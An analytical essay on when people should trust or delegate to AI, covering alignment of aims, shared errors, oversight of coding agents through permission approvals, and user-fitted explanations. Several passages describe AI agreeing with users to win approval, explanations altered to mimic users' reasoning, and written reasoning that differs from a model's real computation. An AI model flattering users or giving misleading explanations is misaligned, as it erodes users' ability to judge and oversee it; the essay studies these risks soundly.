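How closely an AI must match its user varies between users. With an AI whose error is 0.2, the novice can accept a mismatch about seven times as large as the expert can. Experts should demand a closer match because they gain less from the AI's accuracy, even if they care no more about their own priorities than novices do.

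Accuracy also can't make up for every difference in aims. Even an AI that never made an error would be worse than the medic if its aims differed from hers by more than 0.3. The performance view is right that she should accept some mismatch in return for better estimates, but the most she should accept depends on how well she decides on her own.

### How stakes and uncertainty change the answer

In this model, higher stakes alone don't change the tolerable difference, because if every mistake becomes ten times as harmful, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold. Yet participants in the survey thought a match mattered more when the stakes were high.

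One possible reason is that delegation also saves time and effort, which don't become more valuable just because the decision does. Let $t$ be the value of the time saved and $k$ a multiplier for the stakes. The medic should then delegate when

$$b^2 < s^2 - e^2 + \frac{t}{k}$$

For the earlier AI with an error of 0.29, setting $t$ to 0.05 raises the tolerable difference from 0.08 to 0.24 at ordinary stakes ($k = 1$). At ten times the stakes, the tolerable difference is only 0.10. Someone may therefore reasonably let a poorly matched AI choose a restaurant but insist on a close match for a decision about a ventilator. In an emergency, though, the medic's time may also save lives, in which case $t$ grows with the stakes.

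The inequality also assumes that the medic knows how far the AI's aims differ from hers. If she doesn't, she has to average over the possibilities. With an expected difference of $\bar{b}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, the condition becomes

$$\bar{b}^2 + \sigma_b^2 + e^2 < s^2$$

Her uncertainty about the match therefore counts against delegation just as an actual mismatch does, and a known, moderate difference can be better than a match she can't be sure of. Suppose the medic's error is 0.3 and two AIs each have an error of 0.2. The first differs from her by exactly 0.2, which gives 0.08 on the left and 0.09 on the right, so she should delegate to it. The second matches her on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.25. That gives 0.1025 on the left, so she should decide herself rather than delegate to it.

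*Accept or Reject* cites Ottaviani's result that asking an employee for advice is better than delegating when a manager is uncertain how far the employee's aims differ from their own. This could be one reason people in the study by Park and colleagues refused an AI adviser much more often when it would act for them than when they would only consult it.

### Delegating one task or everything

The blood example concerns one kind of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that, for ideally rational people and AI systems, delegating every decision a person might face requires near-perfect alignment. She must be willing to adopt the AI's preferences over any two courses of action once she learns what the AI believes and wants. The condition is so strict because it covers all possible choices, so a disagreement about any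 two actions will affect some choice.

A user can accept more disagreement when she delegates only a limited set of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a person who will be offered a bet on rain and thinks rain is 50% likely. She can delegate the decision to an agent whose forecast is always 60% or 40%. She believes that he is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain whenever he says 60% and stay dry whenever he says 40%. Whatever the odds of the bet, she expects to do at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding herself. She would still disagree with him about some bets. When he says 60%, he turns down a bet that risks 90 cents to win 10 cents if it rains, which she would accept if she knew his forecast.

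They add a third factor, which they call reach, to alignment and accuracy. An AI can encounter problems and have options that the person wouldn't. For example, software might triage casualties at several sites at once, while a medic can attend only one. Even if its decisions at her site were slightly worse than hers by her own standards, she might prefer the overall result. But greater reach can count against an AI if it gets into riskier situations than she would.

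### Where the model breaks down

The inequality can't represent a hard constraint, such as a medic's refusal of any AI that favours its own unit, because a small $b$ is almost negligible when squared. The medic has to check the constraint first and apply the inequality only to AIs that pass.

The inequality also leaves out the AI's reasons. An AI with $b = 0$ counts as a perfect match even if it chooses the right amount of blood for reasons the medic finds bizarre. She may not mind, and on the performance view she shouldn't. If she does mind, as the survey's rankings suggest some people would, she will demand more than the inequality requires.

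Other assumptions are easier to relax. In the models of Ottaviani and Dessein, delegation beats asking for advice when aims differ only a little. *Accept or Reject* contrasts its own findings with these models, which rely on a continuous choice, such as an amount, and a symmetric loss. Many decisions are yes-or-no choices, and errors in one direction may do more harm than errors in the other. A closer match also isn't always better. Anesi and Seidmann study managers who limit which actions an employee may choose. If the employee's aims differ moderately from the manager's and only a finite number of situations can arise, the manager may not prefer an employee whose aims are slightly closer.

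People also have to estimate their own errors, and may underestimate them. A medic whose typical error is 0.3 but who believes it is 0.2 will reject an AI with an error of 0.2 unless it matches her perfectly. The model is therefore better at showing when people should delegate than at predicting when they will. Hamman and Martínez-Carrasco (2021), in *Managing Uncertainty*, tested a related model in which managers choose a team and decide whether to delegate. Their experimental data only partly supported it.

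### An experiment on shared goals

Lee (2024) observed people's choices directly in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*. The 132 participants, mostly recruited at a university, played a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, for the relationship with the clinic and for the severity of their condition. Lee told participants to get as many points as possible overall while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for each point they fell short of that margin.

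After making their own selection, participants saw the point totals of a selection by a collaborator, supposedly either a person or software. They could keep their own selection or accept the collaborator's. Of the 66 participants whose collaborator had met the target, 39 accepted, compared with none of the 66 whose collaborator had missed it.

The effect is much larger than the one the medics showed in their forced choices, but the experiment didn't separate goals from performance. A collaborator who missed the target would have lost the clinic clients, so participants had good reason to reject its selection even if they didn't care about shared goals. Lee varied $b$ in the inequality so widely that accuracy couldn't matter. Participants also accepted or rejected one finished selection, which is closer to taking advice than to handing over future decisions.

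About 40% of participants rejected the "aligned" collaborators, and many of them seem to have had different goals from the ones Lee assigned. Across the experiment, 42 participants set their own goals, and 38 of these gave priority to the sickest patients, often because they considered that a doctor's duty. The "aligned" collaborators shared the assigned goals rather than the ones these participants had adopted. Developers could easily make the same mistake by aligning an AI with a hospital's stated policy and assuming that the doctors there follow it.

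More people accepted the aligned selection from a supposed human (24) than from software (15). Lee found no significant difference, but her test compared only the numbers who accepted and left out those who refused. If 33 people saw each collaborator, 73% accepted the human's selection and 45% the software's, and a standard comparison of these proportions gives p ≈ .02. Some participants said they wanted to protect the human collaborator's feelings, and some even considered the collaborator's chances of promotion. People may delegate to a colleague for reasons that would not apply to an AI, however closely it matched them.

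### Can control replace a match?

If users can adjust an AI, a poor match at the start may not matter much, since they can correct it. Control also changes whom they have to trust. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) found across four experiments that trust in an AI's creator carried over to the AI more strongly when the creator could steer it, and less strongly when the user could. This makes sense, because an AI that follows the user's instructions depends less on its creator's aims. But a weaker link to the creator doesn't mean users trust the AI more, so we can't tell from this result whether steering makes up for a poor match.

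Users also have to know how to direct the AI. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) studied AI agents that make risky choices on people's behalf, and cites earlier evidence that people differ greatly in how well they can state their preferences. Giving the AI a person's past choices can reduce the resulting misalignment. People were also mistaken about which kind of information would better convey their preferences. A user with full control over an AI might therefore make it match her preferences less well.

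Approving each action is a more direct kind of control. In Dessein's model, a manager who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the manager's and employee's aims differ extremely. An employee who expects a veto can tailor proposals to get them approved, which wastes some of the employee's knowledge. An AI that doesn't anticipate the veto wouldn't do this, but checking its proposals would still take a person's attention.

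Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence that people who can stop an AI's dangerous actions often don't. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Users approved 97% of its requests for permission. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

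Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so independent researchers should repeat the study. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Perhaps they care whether the agent approaches a task as they would, but not whether it runs the same commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

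### Does experience replace a match?

People also give coding agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share exceeded 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent, rather than simply giving up control.

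Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that the default setting required approval for every action, and that some users may just have taken a while to change it. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked how the agent worked had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

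In August 2026, Anthropic began letting its AI work without individual approvals by default in new sessions on most of its subscriptions. This will make later figures harder to interpret, because users who never change the setting will look as trusting as those who chose it deliberately.

Expertise in the task seems to have a similar effect to experience with the tool. The agent took about five actions for each prompt from a novice, compared with 12 for an expert. This looks inconsistent with the prediction that experts should demand a closer match, but an expert can describe what she wants more precisely, which brings the agent's aims closer to hers before it starts, and she can spot mistakes afterwards. The agent also saves her a lot of typing. Part of the pattern may be circular, because Anthropic had its model Claude judge expertise from the same sessions, partly by how precisely users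 gave directions.

Some people rely on AI for reasons other than experience or a match in reasoning. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to separate food facts from myths and let them choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. Those who generally prefer to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the answers, spent less time on the explanations and reported relying on the AI more.

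Experience can teach people how accurate an AI is and how far its aims differ from theirs. Learning about the difference in aims reduces $\sigma_b$ and reveals whether there is a match, but it doesn't replace one. A user who discovers a large difference should delegate less over time.

A record of good results can make a match less necessary in coding and investing, where people can see how well an AI performs. In coding, people can judge accuracy fairly easily because programs run or fail, and they can often undo a mistake. In *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, participants divided money between themselves and an AI, and the difference between their returns and the AI's moderately predicted how they changed the amount they entrusted to it. They changed it only about every third turn, possibly because they needed several results to see a pattern.

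Triage rarely provides such a record. A medic may learn that a casualty died, but not whether he would have lived if the AI had treated him first, or whether saving him would have been worth another patient losing a leg. After a hundred cases, she knows mainly how often the AI agreed with her, so her experience can't replace evidence of a match.

The survey by Keswani and colleagues gives a little evidence on whether familiarity with AI reduces the wish for a match. People who used AI more were more likely to imagine a situation where they would prefer human-reasoning AI, but they didn't choose it for significantly more or fewer of the 16 tasks. A better test would give people either a well-matched or a poorly matched agent for several months and record how much they let it do without approval. If that amount grew equally in both groups, experience or habit would be replacing the match, but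 if it grew only with the well-matched agent, people would be using experience to judge how well the agent matched them.

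## When is trust that rests on a match misplaced?

Most experiments on matching measure what makes people trust an AI, which is different from what makes an AI worth trusting. A medic may trust an AI because its reasons sound like hers, but whether she should trust it depends on how well it decides. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes trust calibration as the fit between people's trust in an AI and its actual capabilities. People who trust an AI too much follow it when they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little ignore helpful advice.

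Whether to follow advice or delegate also depends on how well the user would decide alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. If a match makes people more willing to follow both kinds of advice, it raises trust without improving reliance in this sense.

### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

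Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 right. How much the AI can help her depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same questions. If both have an error rate of $e$, and $\varphi$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \varphi\, e(1-e)$$

The correlation between the user's errors and the AI's is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both make exactly the same ones. If each is wrong on 20% of the questions and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, of the questions.

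| Correlation of errors | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right | Doctor's 20 errors that the AI gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 94% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 86% | 8 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 0 |

If the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, she can be 94% sure of an answer when the AI agrees with it, and its disagreement gives her a reason to reconsider 16 of her 20 mistakes. If the AI shares all her errors, she learns nothing from its agreement. But it always agrees with her, so if she judged AIs by how often they agreed with her, she would trust it more than the AI whose errors were unrelated to hers.

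People often treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their medical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance that the patient has the disease, and flags from both, if independent, mean an 83.1% chance. But if both flag the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance stays close to 6.5%, and a doctor who neglects the correlation would wrongly think the patient was probably ill.

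Correlation neglect can make a person decide worse with an AI than without one. Suppose a doctor estimates blood loss by averaging four equally reliable signs whose errors are unrelated, and the AI averages two of those signs. The AI's estimate adds no information, but if the doctor treats it as new evidence and weights each estimate by the number of signs it uses, she gives the two shared signs twice as much weight as the other two. Her average squared error rises by about 11%, though she believes it has fallen by a third. In the model by Amin and colleagues, when the overlap is high, a person who neglects it should either decide without the AI or let the AI make the decision entirely.

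Shared errors matter less to a doctor who hands over the whole decision, because an AI that is right 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions whether or not she would have made the same ones. But shared errors make the AI's mistakes harder for her to catch. If she is also right 80% of the time and reviews the AI's decisions by answering the questions herself, she would disagree with 16 of the 20 mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but with only eight if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

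### Advice from similar and dissimilar machines

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to machines that share their errors. To find out which questions most people get wrong, they first had 305 people judge whether a person in a photo was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. They then built equally accurate decision aids that differed only in which questions they got wrong. Human-like aids erred on the questions people found hardest, dissimilar aids on the easiest, and a third kind at random.

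Another 596 people answered 50 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing an aid's advice. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. Despite this feedback, they rated the human-like aids as more useful, more predictable and, wrongly, about six percentage points more accurate than the dissimilar ones.

| | Human-like aid | Dissimilar aid |
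|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Person switched after a disagreement | 43% | 26% |
| Person switched, as a share of all answers | 11% | 15% |

People gave more weight to a disagreement from a human-like aid. The dissimilar aids still changed more answers, because they disagreed more than twice as often. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, although this result was exploratory and only borderline significant.

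Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity helps people tell good advice from bad, and their regression estimates suggest it may make this harder. When an aid disagreed with them and was right, people switched to its answer about 47% of the time if it was human-like and 36% if it was dissimilar. When it was wrong, they switched 34% and 12% of the time. The difference in switching between right and wrong advice was nearly twice as large for the dissimilar aids. This makes sense because a dissimilar aid goes wrong on easy questions, where most people can see the mistake, whereas a human-like aid goes wrong where people have the least reason to trust their own answer.

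The human-like aids resembled people in general rather than each participant, and the researchers made the aids differ as much as possible. An AI tuned to one medic might share more errors with her than these aids shared with any participant, but it might also resemble her only a little.

AI models already share some errors with people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared a model with groups of three people on questions about AI safety. The people got 62.5% right and the model 65.3%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two different AI models. Tuning a model to reason like its user would probably raise the correlation between its errors and people's, and lowering that correlation is hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models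 in forecasting. Researchers instructed the models to correct for human errors, take a contrary view or use different information, but only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks turned the correlation negative.

A model of the user's reasoning can be useful even if the AI doesn't imitate it, because it can help predict when the user will be wrong. Ma and colleagues had people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Their software inferred a set of rules from each person's answers and let the person correct them. It then applied the rules to similar cases with known answers to estimate how likely the person was to be right about a new case. In an experiment with 293 people, those who got help based on both this estimate and the AI's own confidence relied on the AI more appropriately than those who saw only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

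### When an AI agrees too easily

An AI can agree with a doctor without sharing her reasoning, simply by repeating what she has said. Suppose an AI repeats the doctor's answer half the time and gives its own independent answer, with 80% accuracy, the other half. The two will agree on 84 of 100 questions, and 86% of their agreed answers will be right. These figures match the middle row of the first table, so a doctor who saw only the answers couldn't tell an AI that partly shares her errors from one that sometimes repeats her answers.

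Agreement with an AI can strongly affect people's decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams that each had two AI teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the team's answer was wrong and an AI's was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer only 3.9% of the time. That rate rose to 64.5% when the other AI had given the same wrong answer as the team.

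Agreement may not explain all of this increase. Teams were less likely to switch whenever the two AIs disagreed with each other, as they do when one repeats a team's mistake and the other is right. Questions that mislead both a team and an AI may also be unusually hard. Still, people find it much harder to give up a wrong answer when another source seems to confirm it.

The AIs in the tournament were there to answer questions, not to please the players. An AI trained to win users' approval might agree with them more often, and its agreement would then mean less. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants who preferred the reasons-only adviser didn't know that the other two would always back the decision their values favoured. Someone who enjoys being right might not notice such a pattern for a long time.

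### When there is no right answer to share

The argument about shared errors applies only when there is an error to share. When competent medics simply weigh survival and severity differently, an AI with different priorities would make the decision that some other medic would have made, without correcting anyone's error.

Keswani and colleagues argue that some people want an AI to serve as their surrogate, and that in ethical matters they may also want it to act for what they regard as the right reasons. For such a user, following her principles is part of the task. An AI that allocates kidneys by somebody else's principles fails at that task, just as a lawyer fails a client by pursuing a settlement the client doesn't want, however good the terms.

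This reply is right about values, but most hard decisions also depend on facts. To choose between two casualties, a medic has to estimate how likely each is to survive and decide how much survival should count. Her estimates can be wrong, so she would benefit from an AI that makes different errors. But she has reason to want the AI to agree with her about how much survival should count. The best delegate might therefore give survival the same weight she does but estimate the chances in its own way.

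An alignment score based on decisions doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of match. Suppose the medic consistently underestimates how many patients survive a certain wound. An AI that makes the same mistake will match her decisions better than one that shares all her priorities but estimates survival correctly. Tuning the AI to maximise the score will therefore make it repeat her mistake.

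### Explanations fitted to the user

An AI's explanation can resemble the user's reasoning even when the AI's actual reasoning doesn't. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, created this situation in an experiment with 167 participants. Participants first made decisions without an AI, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to different criteria. In the main part, for each of 50 decisions, participants decided alone, saw an AI's prediction and an explanation of it, and then decided again.

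The predictions were always the AI's own, but the researchers altered most of the explanations. They mixed the weights the AI had used with the weights the participant used:

$$\text{stated weight} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{AI's weight} + \alpha \times \text{user's weight}$$

Suppose the AI predicts a person's income with 80% of the weight on education and 20% on hours worked, while the participant does the reverse. If $\alpha$ is 0, the explanation gives the AI's real weights. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, it gives 35% for education and 65% for hours, which is plausible and close to how the participant thinks, but false. Participants saw ten cases at each of five levels of $\alpha$ and didn't know about the changes.

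Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75, both when they predicted incomes and when they predicted whether people on dates wanted to meet again. In the dating task, agreement also rose at 0.25, but the researchers don't list an increase at 0.5, so the result at 0.25 may be due to chance. Only the explanation had changed, so the advice was no better in any of these conditions.

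In a third task, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Fitted explanations had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the AI, perhaps because they were more careful with a serious decision. But their trust and satisfaction rose, most clearly from 0.75 upwards. A researcher who measured only trust or only decisions would have wrongly concluded either that the explanations had made the AI better or that they did nothing.

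Yang, Kagawa and Baba also report that closer alignment made participants more uniformly susceptible to the AI's influence. Differences between people usually provide some protection, because a sceptical colleague may question advice that others accept. Explanations fitted to each person could weaken that protection.

After the experiment, the researchers told participants about the adjustments they had made. For the task about reoffending, 71.8% of participants objected to such adjustments, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more accepting of adjustments to predictions about dating, but still expected disclosure.

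The dermatologists trusted an AI slightly more when its reasons for diagnosing melanoma overlapped with theirs, and those reasons described features it had actually used. But Yang, Kagawa and Baba's participants responded to an overlap that the researchers had made up. A company that wanted this trust could therefore rewrite its AI's explanations for each user, which would probably be much cheaper than making the AI reason as each user does.

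### Physicians and visible reasoning

Doctors may be better than online participants at judging an AI's reasoning in their own field. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare two versions of OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases with medical images, mostly from examinations and textbooks. One version could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it displayed these steps. The other wrote out its reasoning but had no tools.

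The physicians judged which reasoning they trusted more, partly by how closely it followed their own way of reaching a diagnosis. They preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases. They then ranked the final answers of both versions and of an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. Trust in the reasoning correlated with willingness to adopt the answer (Spearman's ρ = 0.61).

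The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when physicians ranked a wrong answer first. Physicians did this with 49 (23.9%) of the tool-using version's wrong answers and with 27.4% of the wrong answers from the version without tools. Those 49 were nearly a third of the 154 answers from the tool-using version that physicians ranked first.

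However, these rates probably overstate how often physicians would act on a wrong answer. The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, even if all three were wrong, and a doctor might not use an answer just because it was better than the other two. They also ranked 105 of the tool-using version's 110 correct answers first, so they could tell good answers from bad ones quite well. Their preference for that version's reasoning was partly justified, since it was right more often than the version without tools. Because closeness to their own reasoning was only one of several criteria, the study can't show how much of the over-reliance came from a match.

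Other research also suggests that people have trouble rejecting wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 questions where a model had little confidence, people who saw its answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI advice may have led to worse decisions when it came with explanations.

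In the trivia tournament, the features that made explanations persuasive often differed from those that made them reliable. Signs that an AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently predicted correct answers well, but players' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and similar wording. Only one kind of feature, whether the explanation cited evidence from the question itself, was among the best predictors of both correct answers and players' choices.

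### What stated reasons can't show

Even a developer who wants to give honest explanations may not be able to. Keswani and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the computation that produces its answer, and they note that researchers are unsure whether anyone can ever fully check such text. Even if a model is trained on a written set of principles and cites one the user shares, nobody can reliably verify that the principle influenced the decision or that the model will follow it in unfamiliar cases.

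Whether an AI's displayed steps really produced its answer matters less when the user can check the answer another way. One of Yan and colleagues' cases concerned a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The version with tools looked up a guideline, found that adenosine is dangerous for patients like her, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician can read the guideline herself, so she can accept the recommendation without knowing whether the displayed steps produced it.

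A medic can't check a choice between two casualties in this way. She can confirm that the man the AI chose had worse injuries, but not that it chose him for that reason rather than for his uniform. False explanations are therefore hardest to detect in the decisions where people have the best reason to want the AI's reasoning to match their own.

An interpretable model, whose decision process the user can read, can remove much of this doubt. The medic can see whether the rules include a casualty's unit and where any thresholds lie, without inferring the match from a sample of decisions or the AI's description of itself.

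A model can be easy to read without reasoning the way its user does. A weighted sum, for example, may still seem foreign to someone who decides by thresholds. Readable rules can also be bad ones. A medic may recognise her own rules in a model and approve of them without noticing that they lead to poor results.

Trust can also be misplaced when the rule matches but its inputs are wrong. In the triage software by Adams and colleagues, a simple rule makes the choice using scores from a language model. If the model underrates some patients' pain, the decisions could be biased even if the medic has read the whole rule and found that it matches hers exactly.

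### Should the AI match what users say or what they do?

Interpretable models can also show people something unwelcome about themselves. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but favours elite degrees. A model fitted to her past hiring decisions might show that she treats such a degree as equal to three years of experience, which she may not have known.

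A user whose past decisions conflict with her stated principle would probably trust an AI that copied those decisions, but by that principle her trust would be misplaced. She might stop trusting an AI that followed the principle, even though she had asked it to.

The worst case would be an AI that imitated her past decisions but explained its own in terms of her principle. She would recognise the decisions and approve of the reasons, so she would have no reason to look further. Developers could produce such an AI without intending to, by training it on her past choices and, separately, on which explanations she liked.

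Keswani and colleagues recommend following the principle, and there is a good case for this, because people who fail to live up to a principle often want help. But what people say about their values isn't always a better guide than what they do. The manager may have praised diversity because her employer expects it. Or her choices may reflect something she knows but hasn't put into words, for instance that graduates of certain programmes need less training for this job.

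Her words and her record aren't enough to settle this, so she needs to see the conflict before anyone builds the AI. She could judge some past applications again with the university names hidden, compare the results with her original decisions, and say which she stands by. If she prefers the new decisions, the AI should follow her principle. If she still prefers the old ones and can say why, her principle was incomplete, and the AI should state the preference for elite degrees openly. Ma and colleagues had people correct rules inferred from their own choices, so that the rules described how they did decide. The manager could adapt this method by editing the rules to describe how she wants to decide.

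Her considered view still doesn't settle what is fair to the applicants. An AI that followed it would deserve her trust as a delegate, but the match with her reasoning would give a rejected applicant no reason to trust it.
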